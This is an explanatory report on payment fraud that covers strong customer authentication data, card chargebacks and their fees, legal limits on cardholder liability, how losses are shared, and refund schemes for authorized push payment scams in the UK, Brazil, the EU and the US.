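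These ratios do not measure the effect of SCA, because providers do not choose at random which payments to authenticate. For example, credit transfers, in which a bank sends money directly to another account, had higher fraud rates with SCA than without it. The EBA and ECB point out that banks tend to apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers, while the exempt group includes payments between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems, which criminals rarely target. They do not conclude that SCA is less effective for transfers.

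Selection affects the card figures too, but in both directions. The group without SCA includes contactless payments in shops, which have a fraud rate close to zero and make SCA look less useful than it is. It also includes remote payments initiated by merchants, which had a fraud rate of 12 to 15 basis points in 2024 and have the opposite effect. Criminals may seek out payments that need no SCA. If they do, some of the gap is fraud that moved to those payments, and SCA prevented less fraud overall than the ratio suggests.

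The comparison between countries is weaker still. The card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the counterpart was outside the EEA than for domestic payments. But the figures imply that payments between EEA countries also had roughly five times the domestic fraud rate, even though the same SCA rules covered both. About 70 percent of European card fraud crossed a border and only 30 percent involved a counterpart outside the EEA, so about 40 percent crossed a border within the EEA. The overall cross-border fraud rate was a little over seven times the domestic rate.

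Cross-border purchases are probably more often online, which would explain part of the seventeenfold difference. Payments to merchants outside the EEA also had substantially higher fraud rates even when the payer used SCA, so the lack of an SCA requirement abroad may well matter, but it can't explain the whole difference.

The results for the low-risk exemption are also ambiguous. Remote card payments exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of about 8 basis points in the second half of 2024, close to the average of 9.1 for all remote card payments that year. Perhaps risk analysis is not very good at picking out safe payments, or perhaps it is good enough to keep fraud near the average without SCA. Remote payments to trusted payees had a lower fraud rate, about 2 basis points.

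In a press release on the findings, the EBA (2025) concluded that the SCA requirement, introduced in 2020, had helped to reduce fraud. That seems likely, at least for stolen card details, since a thief who has only the card number cannot easily pass a check on the owner's phone. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the data begin in 2022 and there are no earlier figures from before the requirement to compare them with. A better test would ask for extra proof of identity on a randomly chosen half of a set of similar payments.

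SCA also does little when the real customer approves the payment by mistake. Someone who believes a criminal's story will enter the passcode willingly, and dynamic linking does not help if they think the payee on the screen is genuine. Manipulation of the payer accounted for about 9 percent of remote card fraud by value in 2024, but it is much more common in bank transfers. A customer could make the same mistake when confirming a purchase that a hijacked agent set up.

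## How does a chargeback reverse a card payment?

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $200 headphones from an online shop in the United States. The issuer's model does not flag the payment, and the shop, which does not use 3-D Secure, ships the headphones the next morning. Three weeks later, the cardholder notices the payment on a statement and calls the bank.

### From the phone call to arbitration

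The issuer usually refunds the cardholder, then tries to recover the money. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the issuer can pass the loss to the acquirer, and through it to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorized the payment. US law and the card networks' rules limit the cardholder's share of the loss to little or nothing.

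To start a chargeback, the issuer chooses a reason code. In the April 2024 rulebook from Visa (2024), the code for this case is 10.4, which covers card-not-present fraud. The issuer must report the fraud to Visa and certify that the cardholder denies making or authorizing the payment, but it does not have to show who made it. The equivalent Mastercard code, 4837, accounted for 41 percent of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the acquirer Elavon.

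The issuer then sends a chargeback message for $200 through Visa's network. The acquirer pays the issuer and takes $200 from the merchant under their contract.

The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence through its acquirer. Proof of delivery helps only if the parcel went to an address the issuer had confirmed as the cardholder's. A photograph of the cardholder wearing the headphones or evidence that someone in the same household placed the order would also count. If the merchant sends evidence like this, the issuer has to contact the cardholder again and explain why the cardholder still disputes the payment. In this case the thief used a different address, so the merchant has little to send. Davis Wright Tremaine asks what would count as proof if an AI agent had placed the order.

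The issuer cannot use code 10.4 for a fraudulent payment if the customer passed a 3-D Secure check, or if the issuer reported the fraud to Visa as manipulation of the account holder.

### Deadlines and fees

If the issuer rejects the merchant's evidence, the acquirer can ask Visa to decide the case, which is called arbitration. Mastercard's procedure is similar, except that the issuer files for arbitration. The Mastercard column below combines Elavon's guide with two from companies that help merchants fight disputes, Chargeblast's *The Ultimate Mastercard Chargeback Guide* and Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*.

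| Stage | Visa, code 10.4 | Mastercard, code 4837 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer starts the dispute | Within 120 days of the payment | Within 120 days of the payment |
| Merchant's side replies | 30 days | Usually 45 days |
| Issuer answers the reply | 30 days | 45 days |
| Filing for arbitration | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fee for the loser | $600 | $500 |

A Visa dispute would reach arbitration 190 days after the payment if everyone used all of their time. A bank that misses a deadline loses the case. Merchants often have less time than the table shows because processors set earlier deadlines, according to the dispute-management company Chargeflow.

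Visa's arbitration fee was $500 until April 2025, according to Justt's *Latest Visa Fee Changes as of April 1, 2025*. Justt also lists fees for slow replies, which rise from $2 per case on days 16 to 20 to $4 on days 26 to 30, and a $15 fee for letting a case expire.

These fees make arbitration a poor bet for small purchases. Suppose the merchant has a probability *q* of winning. Arbitration over the headphones would recover $200 if it won and cost a further $600 if it lost, so it is worthwhile only when

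200*q* > 600(1 − *q*), or *q* > 75%.

For a $2,000 purchase, a 23 percent chance would be enough. Most disputes over ordinary shopping therefore probably end when one side gives up, regardless of who is right.

### Why the network can take the money back

A chargeback works without anyone identifying the thief, because all the other participants are bound by contracts. In a disclosure prepared under Bank of Canada standards, Visa (2025) explains that each financial institution joining its network in Canada signs an agreement to follow Visa's rules, which require acquirers to pay chargebacks. If a bank that owes money does not pay on time, Visa makes the debit itself.

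The debit is also easy to make because banks settle net, paying or receiving one daily balance instead of a separate sum for each purchase. If an acquirer is due $5,000,000 for the day's sales and owes $200 for a dispute, it can simply receive $4,999,800.

Each dispute refers to one recorded payment, which the issuer can dispute under code 10.4 only once and for no more than the original amount. The merchant replies with evidence from its records of devices, logins and deliveries.

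The merchant may have gone out of business by the time the dispute arrives. Visa's rules make the banks liable to each other, so the acquirer owes the $200 whether or not it can collect from the merchant. Visa is responsible for settlement if a bank fails, and it requires collateral from some of the banks.

The acquirer's risk is greatest when customers pay long in advance. If a company sells tickets and goes bankrupt before the concert, the ticket holders can dispute the payments under a different code, for goods or services they never received. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, from 2021, gives issuers 120 days from the last date the customer expected delivery to file a dispute, up to 540 days after the payment. Visa reported a large increase in these cases during the COVID-19 pandemic. An acquirer that serves a ticket seller could owe refunds on sales from almost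 18 months earlier, so it has good reason to check the seller's finances or hold back some of its takings.

### What the chargeback restores

A chargeback usually restores the cardholder to their earlier financial position by moving the loss to the merchant. Reversing the payment does not necessarily undo what happened because of it.

Suppose the shop paid $140 for the headphones and the thief resells them for $120. Ignoring fees, this is where each party stands compared with before the fraud.

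| Party | After the purchase | After the refund | After the chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | −$200 | $0 | $0 |
| Issuer | $0 | −$200 | $0 |
| Merchant | +$60 | +$60 | −$140 |
| Thief | +$120 | +$120 | +$120 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 |

The cardholder's balance is back where it started, but the refund and the chargeback only move the loss among the cardholder, issuer and merchant. Leaving out the thief's gain, the three together are $140 worse off in every column.

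In practice, a chargeback slightly increases the total loss, because handling the dispute takes staff time at both banks and at the merchant. The merchant also pays its processor a fee for each chargeback, usually $15 or more, according to Chargeblast.

How much a chargeback restores depends on what the thief bought. If the shop had not yet shipped the headphones, it could cancel the order and return the $200, and nobody would lose money. A software company would also lose little, since another copy costs it very little and it may be able to disable the one it sold. McKenzie observes in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that sellers of games and software, whose margins are often above 90 percent, can accept much more fraud than sellers of consoles. A shop that sold the thief a $200 gift card from another retailer would lose nearly the full $200.

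### Disputes over genuine purchases

The cardholder's denial is enough to start a chargeback, so a customer who did buy the headphones can also dispute the charge. The industry calls this friendly fraud, although some of it is an honest mistake, such as when a cardholder doesn't realize that a family member used the card. A customer who does it deliberately keeps the headphones and gets the $200 back, and the merchant loses the same $140 as before.

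Reliable figures for this kind of abuse are hard to find. In a press release about new dispute tools, Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019. Visa (2024) had earlier estimated that consumers disputed about $11 billion in charges with US issuers in 2023, up from $7.2 billion in 2019. Both figures include disputes over stolen cards, undelivered goods and billing errors as well as abuse. Card spending also grew over those years, so the increase does not show that customers became less honest.

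The share of disputes that merchants win would not show how many disputes are dishonest either, because merchants have little reason to contest small purchases and can lose to a dishonest customer if they kept poor records. Adyen's survey shows only that many businesses have had such disputes.

Under a Visa rule aimed at repeat customers, a merchant can answer a fraud dispute by pointing to two earlier purchases on the same card that the issuer never reported as fraud. These must be more than 120 days old, by which time the cardholder has normally lost the right to dispute them as fraud, but no more than 365. The device or internet address must match the disputed purchase, and so must at least one other detail, such as the customer's login or delivery address. The payments company RapidCents reports that Visa's April 2026 rules revise this test, with changes starting in October 2026.

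The rule makes it harder for a regular customer to deny making one purchase out of many, since a thief would rarely use the customer's own laptop and address. It doesn't help a merchant whose dishonest customer buys only once.

Issuers also have some reason to question doubtful claims. According to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a US issuer whose ratio of disputes to sales exceeds 150 percent of the regional average pays Visa $5 for each dispute above that threshold. This fee is small compared with the cost of losing a customer.

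### Penalties for merchants with many disputes

Visa also penalizes merchants and acquirers with too many disputes. Under its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa calculates a monthly ratio for card-not-present payments, which is the number of fraud reports plus the number of disputes, divided by the number of settled payments (Visa, 2025). Since April 2026, a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region has counted as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5%, down from 2.2%, and it has at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month.

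Because an issuer must report a fraud before disputing it, one stolen-card purchase can count twice. Suppose a shop has 100,000 online payments in a month, 750 of them fraudulent, and issuers report and dispute all 750. The total is 1,500, or 150 basis points, just enough to put the shop over the limit. Its actual fraud rate by count is 75 basis points, about seven times the Federal Reserve's average of 10.8 for US debit payments, although that average includes in-person purchases. Visa leaves out of the count disputes that the merchant settles early and fraud reports that meet the test based on earlier purchases.

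The fee is $8 for each fraud report or dispute, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a support page from the payment processor Checkout.com. Visa waives the fee the first time a merchant exceeds the limit in any 12 months. After that, the shop in the example could owe $12,000 a month. If each fraud were worth $200, the shop would already be losing $150,000 a month in chargebacks, so the fee would add only 8 percent to that loss.

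Losing its acquirer would probably hurt the shop more. An acquirer pays its own fees when its merchants' combined ratio reaches 50 basis points, and a merchant at 140 basis points raises that ratio while staying under the merchant limit. The acquirer can respond by demanding better fraud checks or ending the contract. Mastercard runs a separate monitoring program.

### Replacing a stolen card number

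A chargeback deals with a payment that has already happened, but the thief still has the card number. The issuer can cancel that number and send the customer a new card, a remedy that doesn't exist for a leaked date of birth. This works because the number only identifies an account and holds no money itself. The issuer links the existing account to the new number and declines any payment made with the old one, including payments by people who bought copies from the thief.

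A few payments can still get through because some merchants, such as transit operators, accept small payments without contacting the issuer first. The customer may also have to update the card details for subscriptions.

Visa's rules give the issuer a strong reason to deactivate a compromised card quickly. Once the issuer has reported fraud on a card number, it generally cannot use a fraud chargeback for any payment it later approves on that number. If the issuer left the old card active after the cardholder's call and the thief bought a second pair of headphones for $200, the issuer would probably have to bear the loss.

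## Who bears the loss when a card payment is fraudulent?

The card networks' rules divide fraud losses between banks and merchants. The law limits how much of a loss the card issuer can make its customer bear, and the limit depends on the country, the type of card and sometimes how quickly the customer reports the fraud.

### Legal limits on the cardholder's share

In the United States, credit cards have the strongest protection. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50 or the amount the thief obtained before the cardholder told the issuer, whichever is less. According to *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments, the cardholder owes nothing if the thief used only the card number, for example to order online or by telephone. An issuer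 can charge the cardholder only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, such as a signature or fingerprint, and the card number alone does not count.

An issuer must investigate before charging even the $50, and it can't automatically reject a claim just because the cardholder didn't file a police report. A company with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to different terms.

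Under Regulation E, the limit on a debit card customer's liability depends on how quickly the customer reports a lost or stolen card. The table summarizes *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online eCFR.

| When the customer reports the card | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the fraud | $500 |
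| More than 60 days after that statement | Up to $500 for the earlier payments, plus any later ones that a report within the 60 days would have prevented |

Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives examples for the Philadelphia Fed. Suppose a customer discovers on Monday that a thief has taken their debit card but does not call the bank until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer can owe $500. If the thief instead spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes at most $150. The customer had until the end of Wednesday to report the theft, so only $50 of Tuesday's spending counts against them. A call by then would have prevented Thursday's spending, so the customer is also liable for that, up to a total of $500.

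If the fraud did not involve a lost or stolen card, the customer owes nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the statement. According to the CFPB's commentary on Regulation E, carelessness does not raise the limits on a customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. But the trade body America's Credit Unions, in *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, complains that Regulation Z protects cardholders much more than Regulation E does.

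In the EU, PSD2 lets an issuer charge a customer up to €50 for payments made with a lost or stolen card before the customer reports it. The customer owes nothing if they could not have noticed the loss in time, or if the issuer did not require strong customer authentication (SCA), unless the customer committed fraud. But if the issuer did require SCA and the customer was grossly negligent, the customer can owe the full amount.

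Banks and customers often disagree about what counts as gross negligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on a Polish case, describes a woman who was selling something online when she followed a link to a copy of her bank's website and entered her login details. A thief used them to transfer about €700 from her account. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court ruled that in such a case the bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It can then try to recover the money, but must prove gross negligence. It can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The case was about a bank transfer, but the same rule covers cards.

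The planned EU payment regulation will replace these rules. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives December 14, 2026 as the date of the European Parliament's final vote. With the 21-month wait that follows, PSD2 should govern card fraud until at least October 2028.

### Zero-liability policies

Card networks go further than the law requires. Benton notes that Visa, Mastercard and Discover generally promise consumers zero liability for unauthorized debit payments, with some exclusions. If the customer's account agreement includes this promise, Regulation E prevents the bank from holding the customer liable for more.

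The exclusions matter most for prepaid cards. Both networks' policies exclude some commercial cards. Visa's also excludes anonymous prepaid cards and payments that another network processed, while Mastercard's excludes unregistered prepaid cards, such as gift cards. Both networks expect customers to look after their cards and report fraud promptly.

### Liability shifts for chip cards and 3-D Secure

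Two other network rules move losses between issuers and merchants, depending on who used the stronger security method.

| Type of fraud | Who paid before the shift | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Copied card used in a shop | Issuer | Merchant, if the real card has a chip and the shop's terminal cannot read chips. Otherwise the issuer |
| Stolen card number used online | Merchant | Issuer, if the payment passed through 3-D Secure. Otherwise the merchant |

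Suppose a criminal copies the magnetic stripe of someone's card onto a blank card and uses it to buy $200 headphones in an American shop. Before October 2015, the issuer would normally have borne the loss. Since then, the shop bears it if the real card had a chip but the shop had only a stripe reader. If the shop had a chip terminal but the real card had no chip, the issuer still bears the loss. This rule gives issuers a reason to issue chip cards and shops a reason to install terminals that read them.

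For online purchases, the liability shift to the issuer applies even if the issuer accepted the customer's identity without a challenge. Under a similar rule in European law, a merchant or acquirer that does not accept strong customer authentication (SCA) must compensate the issuer for the resulting fraud.

### Who paid for US debit card fraud

Despite the $50 limit and the promise of zero liability, US debit cardholders bore more than a fifth of fraud losses in 2023, up from almost none in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of large issuers. In the table, the losses per $10,000 of spending are each party's share multiplied by the overall fraud rate.

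| Who bore the loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Per $10,000, 2011 | Per $10,000, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | Under $0.14 | $3.84 |
| Total | | | $7.80 | $17.63 |

The issuers' share of fraud losses fell by more than half, but their losses per $10,000 of spending barely changed because fraud more than doubled as a share of spending. Merchants and cardholders bore nearly all of the increase.

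The merchants' figure may be slightly too high. The Federal Reserve assumes that acquirers pass every chargeback on to merchants, but an acquirer has to absorb the loss when a merchant has gone bankrupt.

Merchants' share of fraud losses grew largely because people now shop online more. Card-not-present payments rose from 9.6 percent of US debit payments by number in 2009 to 34.4 percent in 2023. Merchants bore 65.1 percent of card-not-present fraud losses in 2023, slightly less than in 2011, but this type of fraud had grown to more than half of the total. Merchants bore roughly a third of the losses from other types. If card-not-present fraud had been a quarter of the total in 2023 and nothing else had changed, merchants would have borne about 40 percent of all losses, close to their share in 2011.

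Prepaid cardholders bore 56.3 percent of the fraud losses on their cards, or about $176 per $10,000 of spending. The published rates imply that prepaid cards made up about 1 percent of the spending in these fraud figures but around 43 percent of cardholders' losses. One likely reason is that, under Regulation E, issuers of many prepaid accounts do not have to apply the liability limits until they have verified the customer's identity.

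Even without prepaid cards, cardholders bore about 15 percent of losses in 2023, far more than the overall share of under 2 percent in 2011. In the Kansas City Fed's figures, which exclude prepaid cards, cardholders' loss rates rose between 2021 and 2023 both in shops and online. For in-person payments on dual-message networks such as Visa and Mastercard, merchants' losses fell by 1.0 basis point and issuers' by 0.2, while cardholders' rose by 0.8.

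The published data do not show why these customers were not refunded. Some probably reported the fraud too late, and issuers may have rejected other claims because they believed the customer had made the payment. Gaps in the zero-liability policies may also contribute. Visa's policy, for example, does not cover payments processed by other networks, even if the debit card has a Visa logo. Cardholders bore about 21 percent of non-prepaid debit losses on single-message networks, compared with 14 percent on dual-message networks.

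The survey does not cover US credit cards, so none of this applies to them. Under Regulation Z, credit cardholders probably bear a much smaller share of the loss.

### Who paid for European card fraud

In the EEA, card users bore 38 percent of fraud losses in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. That share is larger than in the United States, but the fraud rate is lower. Fraud was 3.3 basis points of European card spending, so users lost about €1.30 per €10,000 spent, compared with $3.84 per $10,000 for holders of US debit and prepaid cards.

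Countries varied widely around the average. Users bore 12 percent of card losses in Malta and 13 percent in Ireland, but 87 percent in Slovenia and 93 percent in Lithuania. All four belong to the EU, so PSD2's €50 limit applied in each.

The EBA and ECB suggest several possible reasons. National authorities may interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently, and customers in some countries may find it harder to pursue a complaint. Payment providers may report losses inconsistently. In a country with very few fraud cases, a handful of large ones could change the result. Some users may also have received insurance refunds, which the figures leave out.

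Even so, users could hardly bear nine tenths of the losses in any country if banks charged most victims no more than €50. Either many banks reject claims, or many victims never make them. The Court of Justice's ruling should reduce rejections based on negligence, but it does not help victims whose bank says they authorized the payment.

### Should whoever can prevent the fraud pay for it?

Economists commonly argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Banks, not customers, design the card system, so the argument seems to favor making banks liable.

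The security researcher Ross Anderson supported this view by comparing American and British banks in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a paper about cash machine fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was responsible. British banks typically insisted that their systems could not be at fault, so customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" often lost their money. Anderson argued that liability had encouraged American banks to develop better security, including cameras at cash machines. False claims by customers cost the average US bank only an estimated $15,000 a year.

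The argument is plausible because a bank that can blame the customer has little reason to look for the fault and may never learn how the thief got in. But two countries are a small sample, and American and British banks differed in other ways.

Recent European figures show no simple relationship between liability and fraud. Polish users bore 71 percent of card-fraud losses in 2024 and French users 41 percent, yet the fraud rate was more than four times as high for French cards as for Polish ones. This comparison is weak evidence, because countries also differ in how much people shop online and abroad. Low fraud might also lead to weak consumer protection, if voters and regulators see no problem to fix.

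The American chip card shift should be a better test because the rule changed on a known date, but the results were mixed. The Kansas City Fed found that between 2015 and 2021, counterfeit fraud on non-prepaid debit cards fell as a share of in-person spending on single-message networks but not on dual-message ones. The dual-message rate then fell by 0.9 basis points to 8.0 basis points between 2021 and 2023. The delay might be partly due to fuel pumps, which the networks exempted from the shift until April 2021. Nobody knows what the rate would have been if issuers had remained liable.

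The shift appears to have moved the losses as intended. In the Federal Reserve's data for 2023, merchants bore about 57 percent of counterfeit losses on dual-message debit payments, and issuers about 19 percent. Cardholders bore the remaining 23 percent, which is hard to justify as an incentive because they have almost no way to stop a criminal from copying a card at a tampered fuel pump or to make a shop buy a better terminal.

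Regulation E's deadlines are easier to defend, because only the customer can promptly report a missing card. The $500 limit applies only if the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented some of the fraud. The EU plans to use liability similarly for payment providers. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new regulation makes refunds depend partly on whether a provider monitored its transactions properly.

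Often more than one party could have prevented the fraud. When 3-D Secure moves a loss to the issuer, the issuer has more reason to check the customer's identity, but the merchant has less reason to look for suspicious orders, even though it can see the device and the basket. Visa's monitoring program partly offsets this by counting fraud reports as well as disputes, so merchants still have a reason to screen orders when the issuer pays.

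### Do merchants pay for fraud twice?

In *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, the Merchants Payments Coalition argues that merchants pay for fraud in advance through debit card fees and again when it occurs.

The fee it refers to is interchange, which the Federal Reserve caps for issuers with at least $10 billion in assets. The cap is 21 cents per payment plus 5 basis points of the value, and an issuer that meets certain fraud-prevention standards can add another cent. The 5 basis points are meant to cover the average issuer's fraud losses. They amount to $5.00 per $10,000 of spending, close to the $4.99 that issuers lost in 2023.

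If the fee counts as a payment for fraud, merchants paid about $13.80 of the $17.63 lost per $10,000, and issuers as a group roughly broke even. On that accounting, merchants covered two separate sets of losses, their own and the issuers', rather than paying twice for the same fraud. They probably recovered some of this money from customers through higher prices.

Merchants also complain that banks can collect the extra cent even if they do nothing to prevent fraud, as Doug Kantor of the National Association of Convenience Stores told Digital Transactions in *The Fed's Biennial Debit Report Sparks Merchants' Ire*. But the average issuer in the Federal Reserve's survey spent 2.8 cents per payment on fraud prevention, and issuers that spent a cent or less handled only 10.6 percent of payments. The average fee of 24 cents is about twice the average cost of 12.7 cents, which includes authorization,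 clearing, settlement, fraud losses, fraud prevention, customer inquiries and a few smaller items. The Merchants Payments Coalition calculates that banks earn about six times their costs because it counts only the 4.1 cents spent on authorization, clearing and settlement.

The American Bankers Association's reply in Digital Transactions cites a poll it commissioned, in which 50 percent of adults said they trusted banks more than anyone else to protect them from fraud. It points out that average interchange on regulated payments has not risen since 2011 and that card payments bring merchants more sales. These may be good reasons for a shop to accept cards, but they do not explain why merchants should bear half of the fraud losses.

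The Merchants Payments Coalition is right that some banks make money from the fraud part of the fee. The median issuer in the Federal Reserve's survey lost 4.15 basis points to fraud in 2023, less than the 5 that the cap allows. But the fixed allowance also gives issuers an incentive to prevent fraud. An issuer receives the same allowance whether it loses 3 basis points or 7, so if it prevents a $100 loss of its own, it keeps the whole $100. If the cap instead reimbursed each issuer for its actual losses, merchants would pay for any increase in an issuer's fraud losses, and the issuer would have little reason to prevent them.

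## What happens when customers are tricked into sending instant payments?

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending money, so the victim cannot truthfully deny making the payment, as a cardholder can when a thief uses a stolen card number. This fraud is especially hard to undo on instant payment systems such as Faster Payments in the UK, Pix in Brazil and Zelle in the United States, which move money between bank accounts within seconds or minutes at any hour.

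### One false phone call

Suppose a man calls a customer in Leeds and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that a thief has got into her account and that she must move £2,300 to a "safe account" immediately. That is close to the average loss per UK case in the first half of 2026, which was £2,284 based on the totals in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), a summary of figures from the banking trade body UK Finance.

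She opens her banking app and types in the account details the caller reads out. The app warns her that the name on the account does not match. He has told her to expect this because the account is new, so she carries on and approves the payment with her fingerprint.

The money reaches another bank within seconds. The account there belongs to a mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their account, often for a fee. Ten minutes later, the criminals send £1,500 to a second mule at a third bank and £800 to a cryptocurrency exchange. When the customer calls her real bank two hours later, the first mule's account is empty.

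### Why the card protections do not apply

The refund rights that protect cardholders cover payments they did not authorize. This customer entered the amount herself, on her own phone, and passed strong customer authentication, so in law she authorized the payment even though she believed a false story.

A chargeback would not help either, because it recovers money from a merchant through the merchant's acquirer. No merchant was involved in this payment, and the mule has no future sales revenue from which to deduct the money. Unless a special rule applies, the mule's bank has not promised to cover the loss as an acquirer does.

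The payment is also final. The customer's bank cannot cancel it once the other bank has accepted it, even if the two banks settle their own balances later in the day. The customer's bank can request a recall, as it could for a wire, but the money may already have left the mule's account.

Finality benefits honest users. Someone selling a used car can hand over the keys as soon as the money arrives, while a shop that accepts a card online may face a dispute four months later. A rule that made instant payments easy to reverse would leave sellers less certain of keeping the money.

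### The UK makes banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money to APP fraud through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for high-value transfers. The rule also protects very small businesses and eligible charities. The sending bank normally has to refund the customer within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half of the refund. In the example, each bank would pay about £1,150.

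Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes the main limits.

| Limit or exception | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cap | The bank need not refund more than £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | The bank can deduct up to £100 |
| Lack of caution | The bank can refuse a customer who, for example, ignored its warnings without good reason |
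| Late report | The customer must report the fraud within 13 months |
| Payments outside the scheme | International payments, payments to crypto exchanges, and transfers to an account the customer controls |
| Other exclusions | Payments for unlawful purposes, and ordinary disputes about goods or services |

Banks cannot apply the excess or the caution test to a customer whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. The exclusions for crypto and for a customer's own accounts leave a large gap in the scheme's coverage. If the caller had persuaded the customer to send the £2,300 to a crypto exchange, she would have had no right to a refund under the scheme.

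The share of money that victims get back depends on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded 88 percent of the value of reimbursable claims in the first 18 months, but only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims were reimbursable. Frontier Economics compared refunds with nearly all confirmed scams over Faster Payments and found that banks refunded 65 percent by value, up from 54 percent before the rule. UK Finance's count, which also includes international payments and larger companies, gives the same 65 percent for the first half of 2026.

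Frontier Economics calculated that refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent between banks, although some of this variation comes from how banks record claims. One firm rejected over 25 percent of cases because it decided the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that exception. The regulator's policy roadmap (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026, including possible guidance on the caution test, and a decision for May 2027.

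### A refund does not mean the money came back

The customer in Leeds gets a £2,300 refund, but the criminals still have the money she sent. Frontier Economics found that sending banks recovered 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims, and nothing in 72 percent of cases. Out of every £100 in these claims, victims received about £88 in refunds and the criminals kept about £84. If all the recovered money went toward refunds, the banks lost about £72 and the victims £12.

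European figures suggest that recovery is similarly rare. The Payments Association (2026), citing the EBA and ECB, reports losses of €2.2 billion on €2.5 billion of fraudulent credit transfers, although the losses booked in a year do not correspond exactly to the fraud booked in that year.

Brazil has concentrated on recovering the money. Its central bank, which runs Pix, added a Special Return Mechanism (MED, from the Portuguese) in 2021. A victim has 80 days to report the fraud. The victim's bank notifies the receiving bank, which freezes whatever remains in the recipient's account while the two banks examine the claim. If they agree that it was fraud, the receiving bank returns the frozen money. An empty account does not by itself entitle the victim to a refund from the bank's own funds.

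In its early years, the mechanism returned less than a tenth of the money that victims claimed. It could recover money only from the first account that received it, which criminals could empty within minutes. A newer version, mandatory for banks since February 2026, traces the money through later accounts and lets banks freeze it there. In the Leeds example, the newer version might save the £1,500 at the third bank, but probably not the £800 if the criminals had already withdrawn it as cryptocurrency.

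The British and Brazilian approaches could be combined. Mandatory refunds protect victims even when tracing fails, and tracing reduces how much banks lose and criminals keep.

### Narrower protection in the EU and the United States

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer types for a euro transfer with the name on the receiving account, and warn of a mismatch before the customer sends the money. This catches typing errors and some false invoices, but it is less useful when a fraudulent caller has told the victim to expect the warning, or when the victim believes the named account holder is a genuine seller.

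The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would add a right to a refund when a criminal impersonates the customer's own payment provider. Victims would have to report the fraud to the police and the provider, and could lose the refund if they had been grossly negligent. The Leeds customer would probably qualify if she lived in the EU. Someone who paid for a sofa that did not exist generally would not get a refund unless the provider had failed in another duty, such as checking the payee's name.

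Online platforms would also become liable if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A payment provider that had refunded the victim could then claim the money from the platform. Scams that began on platforms accounted for 58 percent of UK cases and a third of losses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. But the rule may do little about marketplace scams where no provider has to refund the victim, because the platform would owe the money to the provider that paid the refund.

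None of this was law in early December 2026, and the refund rules could apply from October 2028 at the earliest. Clifford Chance says the new provisions on payee-name checks and the related liability have a longer transition of 27 months. That would delay them until at least April 2029.

In the United States, a customer's right to a refund depends on who sends the payment. If a scammer tricks the customer into revealing a passcode and then uses it to make the transfer, Regulation E treats the transfer as unauthorized, and the bank must normally refund it. If the same lie leads the customer to send the payment, federal law generally gives no right to a refund.

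This matters for Zelle, a network owned by large American banks that usually moves money between enrolled users within minutes. Since 2023, Zelle's rules have required refunds for some scams in which the criminal impersonates a bank, a government agency or another trusted organization. These rules are narrower than the British one, so a customer who buys concert tickets from a fake seller would usually get no refund. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three large banks over fraud in December 2024 but dropped the case in March 2025. As of June 2026, the UK was still the only country to require refunds for APP fraud, according to Seers in Reuters.

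### Did mandatory refunds reduce fraud?

The British figures appear to contradict each other.

| Source | How it dates a scam | Comparison | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | When the payment took place | Year from October 2024 against April to December 2023 | Down 21% |
| UK Finance | When the bank closed the claim | 2025 against 2024 | Up 19% |
| UK Finance | When the bank closed the claim | First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | Up 22% |

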